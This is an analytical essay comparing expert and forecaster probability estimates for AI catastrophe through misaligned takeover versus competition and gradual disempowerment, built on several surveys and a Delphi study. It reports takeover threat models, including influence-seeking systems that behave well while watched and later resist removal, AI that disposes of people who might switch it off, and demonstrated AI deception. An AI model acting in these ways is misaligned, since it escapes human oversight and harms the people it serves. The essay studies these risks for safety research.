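# Probability estimates for AI catastrophe from competition and gradual disempowerment, compared with estimates for misaligned AI

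## Two routes to catastrophe and what an estimate of each measures

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describes two broad routes to disaster. In the first, AI systems with goals that nobody intended take control of the world. In the second, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work and decisions to AI, each for ordinary reasons such as cost or rivalry, until people have permanently lost their say in how the world runs. Either could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers and forecasters have estimated probabilities for both routes, but these need to be compared carefully because two people can give the same percentage for different events.

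### Misaligned takeover

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned takeover would occur if one or more such systems gained control over humanity against its will. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the usual argument for taking this seriously rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence can have any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people, not out of malice but because they might switch it off and because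 their bodies are raw material.

### Structural catastrophe

A structural catastrophe results from competition, selection or incentives among many actors, with no single AI or person responsible. This use of "structural" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time tended to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse, which both focus on the final cause of the harm, either a careless engineer or a user with bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the danger would stay much the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving.

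One of their examples is the railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent though disputed reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the railways worked as intended. Another is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but its engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. An investigation of the vision software alone would have missed the reason for the death.

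The category is wide enough to include a nuclear war that starts because AI has made missiles and submarines easier to find, giving even a state with defensive aims reason to escalate early. But much of the dispute over probabilities is about gradual disempowerment, the incremental and eventually irreversible loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

### How gradual disempowerment would work

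The standard statement of gradual disempowerment is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Its scenario requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no moment of attack. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human participation. Firms could not produce anything without workers. Governments depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials to carry out orders. Ideas and customs survived only if people adopted them. Ordinary people could therefore influence large institutions without relying on anyone's good will.

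AI then becomes the more competitive alternative, first in routine labour and later in management, administration and the making of culture. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less faithfully than unaided human work does, important work drifts away from those values while people are still doing it.

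Competition penalizes firms and governments that would rather not replace people with AI. A firm that keeps its staff pays more than its rivals and loses business to them. A government that insists on slow human deliberation falls behind one that does not. Over time, the actors with influence are those that switched to AI, regardless of what any of them wanted. An executive may dislike this trend and still have no better option, because a competitor would take the firm's place if it held back.

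Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system weaken resistance in the others, so voters may become less able to check the economy through taxes, regulation or bans. People without wages have less to bargain with in politics. A state that draws its revenue from AI instead of its citizens' work has less reason to protect them. Where AI produces much of what people read and watch, it also shapes what they think is worth resisting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason the economic losses might last. Displaced workers in earlier transitions eventually found new roles, but an AI that can do nearly everything may leave none.

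The last step is irreversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing over authority is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way to restore human influence remains. People might still be alive then, and even prosperous.

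The word "partly" in the opening claim is important because law, custom and sympathy also protect people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners. If that protection outlasted the demand for human labour, the slide could stop well short of catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that every feedback loop in the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh reinforces the danger. Public alarm, organised opposition and open conflict hardly figure, although any of them could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This objection seems stronger against the claim that gradual disempowerment is likely than against the claim that it is possible, since estimating its probability would require some measure of the forces opposing it as well as those driving it.

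### Christiano's two-part story and Kasirzadeh's distinction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already considered resistance in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He thought populist movements might push for reform and some states might slow down AI, but he expected the reforms to be poorly aimed and the states to fall behind economically and militarily.

His story has two parts. In the one he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and these displace the goals people actually care about. Police forces can reduce reported crime or complaints without preventing crime, and companies can raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice such failures and patch them, but the patching eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning. Many people do get richer in the meantime,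 and there may never be a distinct point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the other part, "Going out with a bang", training can produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well while their trainers are watching. They make themselves useful until society depends on them too heavily to recover from a correlated failure. Then a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off cascading failures in automated systems, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the influence-seeking systems that remain.

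Both halves of Christiano's story follow from the same failure, which complicates estimating the two routes separately. He presents both as what happens if people do not solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI to try to do what its operators want. The whimper is slow and diffuse, but misalignment still causes it. He also sees no clear line between a system whose measurable goal has diverged from the real one and a system that was never pursuing the goal, and he thinks the slow decline could quickly turn into the sudden one.

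Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, it results from abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example, set in 2040, combines familiar social harms that make one another worse: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation and the infringement of rights.

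Kasirzadeh's path is close to gradual disempowerment, but it ends in a breakdown. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, nothing has to break down, and the economy and the state might run very efficiently without people controlling them. A probability estimate for one scenario therefore doesn't apply to the other. Estimates also depend on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, considers it by its nature a single decisive event. An estimator who followed that usage strictly would have excluded much of the slow route before choosing a number.

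### What a probability refers to

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so the figures in this debate are degrees of belief. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe their results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. A reader needs four pieces of information to know what one of these estimates is about.

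One difference between estimates is the outcome they measure. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, which may overlap. An estimate of extinction alone will miss most cases of gradual disempowerment, which can leave everyone alive, and any takeover in which the AI systems let people live. Other estimates include far smaller disasters. For the panel of Saeri and colleagues, a "catastrophic" harm could be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and humanity would recover from either.

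The deadline also affects what an estimate measures, since a short one is likely to exclude more of a slow process than of a sudden one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, asked each participant one of three similar questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first named future AI advances as the cause and set no date. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third had no limit and named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The share of respondents who answered above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

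Then there is the question of whether the figure is conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Write C for an existential catastrophe due to AI and A for one particular way in which it could come about. Then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A given C).

The probability of a structural catastrophe depends on P(C), the total probability of an AI catastrophe, as well as on the share of catastrophes that would be structural. Two researchers may agree that half of all AI catastrophes would be structural, but their estimates of P(C) can still differ many times over.

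Adding estimates for different categories counts some outcomes twice if the categories overlap. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers about both parts of Christiano's story. Its description of the slow part excluded any case in which the sudden part, or a takeover by a single superintelligence, also occurred. Respondents who expected the slow part to end in the sudden part would have counted that outcome under the sudden part, which would have lowered the figure for the slow part. The categories used by Saeri and colleagues can overlap. Their "competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, while "dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so a misaligned system that a company rushed to market could fall under both. According to *Clarifications about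 structural risk from AI*, the structural category also overlaps with accidents and misuse.

A "20% risk from AI" can mean different things. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, respondents assumed that an AI existential catastrophe had already occurred, and 20% was their median probability that it came from "other scenarios" outside the five described (the mean was 25%). Someone who accepts that 20% and puts the chance of any such catastrophe at 10% would put the chance of one from these other scenarios at 2%. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, a panel gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 if current practices continue. This estimate is not conditional on a catastrophe having happened, but the harm could be a financial loss. Other percentages measure expected loss rather than the probability of an event. In AI Impacts' *Conversation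 with Paul Christiano*, Christiano spoke of "10% doominess" from AI alignment and explained that the future was 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be. A 20% figure of this kind could describe either a one-in-five chance of losing everything or the certainty of losing a fifth of the future's value.

Estimates for the structural route could be higher than those for misaligned takeover because competition can cause a catastrophe even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The researcher Andrew Critch bases a large separate estimate on this view. Estimates for the structural route could instead be lower because a slow process gives people years to notice and resist. Or the route may lack the distinct events and dates that estimators need, making it harder to analyse. In that case, a low estimate, or the absence of one, would reflect the limits of the available methods more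 than the level of danger.

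## What AI safety researchers say when surveyed

Some surveys of AI safety researchers come closest to a direct comparison because they asked the same people about both routes to catastrophe. Clarke and colleagues ran the most detailed one in August 2020 and published it in June 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. The survey is now dated, because it came before ChatGPT and more than four years before the paper in which Kulveit and colleagues set out gradual disempowerment.

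### The 2020 survey

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author had seen the unpublished full results. Respondents also gave a conditional probability for each of the five scenarios and for "other scenarios".

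| Scenario | What it involves | Mean probability, given an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI (Christiano's "bang") | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | 16% |
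| Easy-to-measure goals (Christiano's "whimper") | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | 15–18% |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, other than in such a war | 15–18% |
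| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The medians were lower, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. That is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is at most 37.5%, because medians, unlike means, do not necessarily add up. For example, someone who gave 40% to one of the three and 5% to each of the other two would have a total of 50%, but two of their three answers would be low.

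The mean estimates for the named scenarios are all close to 17%, which is about what an even split among the six options would give. But few respondents split their answers evenly. Sixty-four percent gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The average distance between a response and the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Because the similar averages conceal this disagreement, they are weak evidence that the scenarios are about equally likely.

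The respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes policy people as somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical people as more worried about technical failures, by very roughly 10% against 15%. That gap is wider than any between the means of the five named scenarios, so a different mix of specialists could have reversed the order of the scenarios.

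Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the classic scenario of a single superintelligent system. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible in itself, since they may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

Two features of the wording probably favoured the slower, more diffuse causes. The easy-to-measure scenario required people to lose only "some influence over the future", whereas the influence-seeking one required extinction or the loss of all influence. Clarke and colleagues also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the survey pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had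 built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents. They also conceded that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

### Moving scenarios between categories

None of the six options matches structural catastrophe exactly. War could count because AI could create the pressures that lead states to fight, as in the cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, but the survey's version ends in deliberate human acts. The easy-to-measure scenario could count as either misalignment or structural catastrophe, because its AI systems are misaligned but competition is probably why companies and governments keep deploying them after people have pointed out the danger.

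The effect of these choices can be worked out from the means. The six means add up to more than 100%, probably because Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. If war and misuse are each set at 16%, the total is 107%, and dividing by that total gives these shares:

| Scenarios counted as structural | Structural share | Misalignment share |
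|---|---|---|
| War | 15% | 47% |
| War and "other" | 38% | 47% |
| War and easy-to-measure goals | 32% | 30% |
| War, easy-to-measure goals and "other" | 55% | 30% |

The rest is misuse, plus "other" where it is not counted as structural. On the narrowest reading, misalignment is three times as likely as a structural cause. Counting the easy-to-measure scenario as structural instead of as misalignment makes the two about equally likely, and adding "other" makes structural causes considerably more likely. The rows differ only in how they classify the same survey answers. At the survey's median of 10% for any AI catastrophe, the structural risk would be between 1.5% and 5.5%. This conversion is rough because respondents with high overall estimates may have divided them among the causes differently from everyone else.

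The structural share therefore depends on what respondents meant by "other". Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024) draws on transcripts of all these answers. Some respondents described automated infrastructure becoming fragile, or a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Others described AI running things like a bureaucracy, without human oversight, or a stable and very bad social order. These answers are mostly structural, but at least a few respondents described variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the last row of the table overstates the structural share.

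The 2020 survey also had no named scenario in which people lose their influence to AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. This is a central case of gradual disempowerment as researchers now discuss it, but respondents who expected it would have had to choose "other".

Martin also scores the scenarios, and the scores suggest why a slow route can look likely and still receive a low probability of existential catastrophe. Martin rates "decay", a group of structural failures without a single destructive war or takeover, high on plausibility but only moderate to low on severity. Martin's reason is that decay has no identifiable failure mode and so no obvious path to existential catastrophe. Martin calls these scores first-pass intuitions, and the lack of an obvious path may only mean that the danger is hard to describe.

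### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a shorter survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about misaligned AI. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

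Neither question separates a sudden takeover from a slow decline. The question about intentions covers misalignment at any speed but excludes catastrophes in which AI does what its deployers want. The question about research can include both kinds of catastrophe, because technical work might also help people coordinate. One respondent included coordination failures in their answer to it, among them nuclear war and a "production web", Andrew Critch's scenario in which automated companies gradually crowd people out. Another respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for AI departing from intentions. They explained part of the difference by saying that alignment might always require giving up some capability, in which case "competition will lead to doom". That respondent counted competition in the misalignment estimate, so a reader looking for structural risk would miss it.

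Bensinger's results are hard to reconcile with those of Clarke and colleagues. Misalignment is one of several causes in the 2020 survey's total, yet Bensinger's median for misalignment alone was three times that total. Part of the explanation is that MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, against 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Their mean answer to Bensinger's question about intentions was 80%, but respondents who named another employer still had a median of 26%. Bensinger suggested that the answer format also contributed. Clarke and colleagues had offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number. The difference between the two surveys is about as large as the widest gap between structural and misalignment shares in the table above.

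### Interviews in 2023 and 2024

Interviews give a better idea of what people have in mind when they name a probability. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project of the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some took a more structural view and spoke of instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. These counts don't reliably show how common each view is among AI safety researchers, because the interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, and did not raise every topic with everyone.

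Nora Belrose was the only interviewee to estimate the two kinds of danger separately, giving about 1% to an AI takeover and about 5% to a permanent concentration of wealth and power. She argued that most people can now sell their labour, which puts some limit on how poor they can become, and that this limit could vanish if AI did every job better. She allowed that AI might create enough wealth to prevent the worst, but thought politics would decide who received it. The harm she rated at 5% could happen without AI disobeying anyone, although some readers would call it a power grab by elites rather than a structural catastrophe.

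Others described structural outcomes without giving a probability. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems embedded in banking and law would fail to follow social and legal rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions, much as depositors do in a bank run. Daniel Filan imagined an AI economy that needed little from people and eventually left them something like a wildlife reserve. David Krueger saw the world's inability to coordinate as the underlying problem, but the process he described ended in an out-of-control system much like the traditional superintelligence. If a survey listed coordination failure and takeover separately, Krueger would have to divide a single scenario between them.

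Four of the 17 interviewees leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story, and the interviewer often had to press people for even one plausible example. This fits the suspicion that structural risks are harder to analyse.

### The 2026 summit survey

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers, which date from February 2026. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

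The organisers did not ask respondents to divide their estimates by cause, so the 25% cannot be split between misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment or other structural catastrophes. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability of extinction to the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. The shares from 2020 cannot be used to split the figure, because they came from different people, applied only to catastrophes due to AI and had no deadline. For the same reasons, the rise from a median of 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026 is not evidence that researchers have become more worried.

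Respondents' comments show that they also disagreed about what they were estimating. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to successors who shared many of those values. A third gave extinction less than a 10% chance and permanent disempowerment a significant chance, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over how they spend their time even today. If AI permanently ran the economy and the state while looking after people well, the first respondent might well exclude that future from their estimate of disempowerment, while the third would probably include it.

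In the comments, one respondent expected competition between companies and countries to produce superintelligence and could not see how humans would keep control of it. In this scenario, competition leads people to build the dangerous system, but the catastrophe itself could be an ordinary misaligned takeover.

The organisers also asked where people working on existential risk should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures" scored +0.51. Misaligned takeover scored −0.14, though people who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it.

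The question was about additional effort, so these scores don't rank the dangers by probability. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems were most neglected. A person could think misaligned takeover is the most likely catastrophe and still believe that enough people are working on it. The shift in attention is also towards the danger of a dictator using AI to seize a country, which is not a structural catastrophe because someone is to blame for it.

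Jan Kulveit, who led the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, commented on the organisers' report and objected to how they presented the results. Kulveit said the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. Kulveit guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Kulveit also thought the question was unclear, and so was not surprised that misaligned takeover scored low. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to mark something down.

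The organisers accepted that the event selected for people worried about existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed takeover by humans using AI. But they thought this affected the answers less than Kulveit suggested. They had soon started ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The survey seemed to them to show a wide range of views.

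Their reply addresses the influence of the memos better than the choice of guests. Another commenter listed five groups whose thinking differs from the cluster Kulveit described, including researchers who study the social and political side of safety and interactions between many AI systems. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. If the researchers most concerned with structural risk were among those missing, the survey might have understated the probability of catastrophe from gradual disempowerment even if it had divided its estimate by cause.

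Two other recent studies cover more specific questions, but neither divides the probability of catastrophe between the two routes. *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) asked 14 researchers how much they agreed with statements on topics such as the value of benchmarks and the implications of advanced AI for animals, so it gives no probability for either route. Saeri and colleagues rated risks separately, but used a far lower threshold for catastrophe.

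## What wider expert panels and forecasters say

The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of the two routes, although its low threshold makes its figures a poor guide to existential catastrophe. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including misaligned AI, competition and the concentration of power, using the same deadline and scale of harm for each.

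The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by late 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The published probability of catastrophe is the average share of points experts gave the catastrophic level.

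### Misalignment, competition and concentrated power

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misaligned AI, which may deceive people or seek power | about 17% | 9% |
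| Competitive dynamics | Races between developers or states that make unsafe releases more likely | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals follows from the fall of 8 points, to 9%, that Saeri and colleagues report.

Under business as usual, the estimates for misalignment, power centralization and competition are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, and the figure for misalignment lies well inside both. These intervals measure roughly how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

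The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Sixty-eight people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, 80 in power centralization and 125 in misaligned AI. People who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than average, and how much more could vary by field.

Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. They suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried experts about overreliance, or that experts were reacting to well-publicised risks outside their own field.

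None of the four risks in the table is the same as gradual disempowerment. Competitive dynamics overlaps with misalignment, and a few identifiable people could cause power centralization. The closest match is "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI and may end up disempowered or less able to think for themselves. "Multi-agent risks", which cover selection pressures and cascading failures among many interacting AI systems, also describe part of the process. The estimates for all 24 risks, including these two, stayed above 5% even with mitigations. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives 14% for governance failure under business as usual, which fits the 14–17% range that Saeri and colleagues report for governance failure and competitive dynamics together.

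The experts' written comments on loss of agency show that they had very different harms in mind. One panellist gave catastrophe a 10% probability under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, and attributed both figures to gradual disempowerment and the locking in of values, which low-cost controls seldom address. Another was thinking of suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support, and gave a 10% probability to "severe" harm, the level below catastrophic. A third expected people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. That panellist thought the worst outcomes might come after the five-year period, but that the best chance of preventing them could fall within it. An estimate of harm by 2030 would miss this risk, because the worst outcomes could become unavoidable before any harm on the severity scale had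 occurred.

### What the Delphi study counts as a catastrophe

The scale of harm has ten columns, and an outcome qualifies if it reaches the top level in any of them. Qualifying outcomes include a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state and a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. Each percentage is therefore the probability of at least one of ten very different disasters.

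Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the 21.5% result for dangerous capabilities as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". Some experts may have had mass death in mind, but an expert who expected only a very expensive cyberattack could have given the same answer.

The financial threshold is also close to losses that already occur. Saeri and colleagues set it at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. One panellist wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, losses can add up to a catastrophe over several years, and one may already be under way. Other panellists could reasonably have pictured a single sudden loss of $100 billion, which is much less likely.

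The scale suits the slow route better than a count of deaths would, because it includes "authoritarian lock-in" and the worldwide loss of rights. An expert could therefore record an outcome in which people survive but lose their say. But the scale puts such an outcome at the same level as a $100 billion loss, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security-related harms than for gradual social and economic shifts. This could have distorted the comparison between the routes by an unknown amount.

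Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for a few risks with no historical record to guide an estimate, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. Since misalignment is among them, structural risks are not uniquely hard to analyse. In the comments on misalignment, some experts pointed to deception that researchers had already demonstrated in AI systems, while others thought current systems had no goals of their own. These experts disagreed about whether the mechanism exists at all, and averaging their answers does not settle that.

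### How much mitigation helps

Mitigations reduce the estimated probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to about 7%. They reduce it less for misalignment, from about 17% to 9%, and least for power centralization, from 18.0% to 11%. On these figures, structural risks as a group are not harder to reduce than misalignment, because competition is easier to reduce and only power centralization is harder.

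The estimate for competition may have fallen so much partly because of how the question was set up. Competition is dangerous mainly because it discourages companies and governments from taking precautions, but the second scenario assumes that they take them. Even experts who thought a race would prevent serious precautions had to estimate the risk as if those precautions had been taken. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how likely companies and governments are to take them. Saeri and colleagues make the related point that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

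They also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. The results do not show whether a large fall meant that a risk was easier to reduce, that efforts against it were already under way, or that it had started from a higher figure.

Experts gave reasons why power centralization would persist that have little to do with how any AI system behaves. The companies that develop AI are well placed to collect its benefits and can use them to strengthen their position. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for such problems, which might also need competition policy and protections for workers. If that is right, progress on alignment would reduce the misalignment estimate more than the one for power centralization.

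### Why the Delphi probabilities cannot be added

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. It is tempting to conclude that some catastrophe by 2030 is very likely. If there were 18 independent risks of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But if the same events accounted for all the risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

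For the same reason, no one can calculate a single total for each route. The chance of a catastrophe from competition or power centralization could be from 18.0%, if one always accompanied the other, to 34.6%, if they never coincided. For misaligned AI or dangerous capabilities, including deliberate misuse, the range is 21.5% to about 38.5%. The two ranges mostly overlap, so it is impossible to tell from these data which route is more likely.

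Competition is particularly hard to separate from the other risks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). The 16.6% estimate for competition may largely reflect catastrophes that are also counted under other risks.

### Forecasts of mass death and authoritarian rule

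In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths.

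The panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this size under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI becomes a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these figures:

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
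| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow progress" here describes the pace of AI development, not the gradual route to catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in most of their work, so the rapid-progress column is more relevant to both routes. About nine-tenths of the risk in that column comes after 2030, even though the rapid progress has happened by then. A survey that stops at 2030, as the Delphi study does, would miss that later risk.

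Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster AI progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This reasoning applies both to misaligned AI and to competition and gradual disempowerment. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The figures cannot be split between misaligned takeover and structural catastrophe. The institute describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI", so some forecasters probably left out a war or collapse to which AI had only contributed. Because only deaths count, a forecaster could consider permanent disempowerment very likely and still answer 0%.

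Another result suggests that dividing the risk by cause would be difficult. With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the share was about 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share regarded dangers such as pandemics or nuclear war as largely separate. The first group was counting AI as a background condition, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, while the second was counting it as a distinct cause.

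The panel did rank possible sources of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. These categories describe where the harm would occur rather than why. An infrastructure failure could result from a misaligned system, an ordinary software fault, or a company automating too quickly to keep up with rivals.

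This question also offers a rough check on the Delphi figures. Experts thought that if the event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives

62% × 25% ≈ 16%

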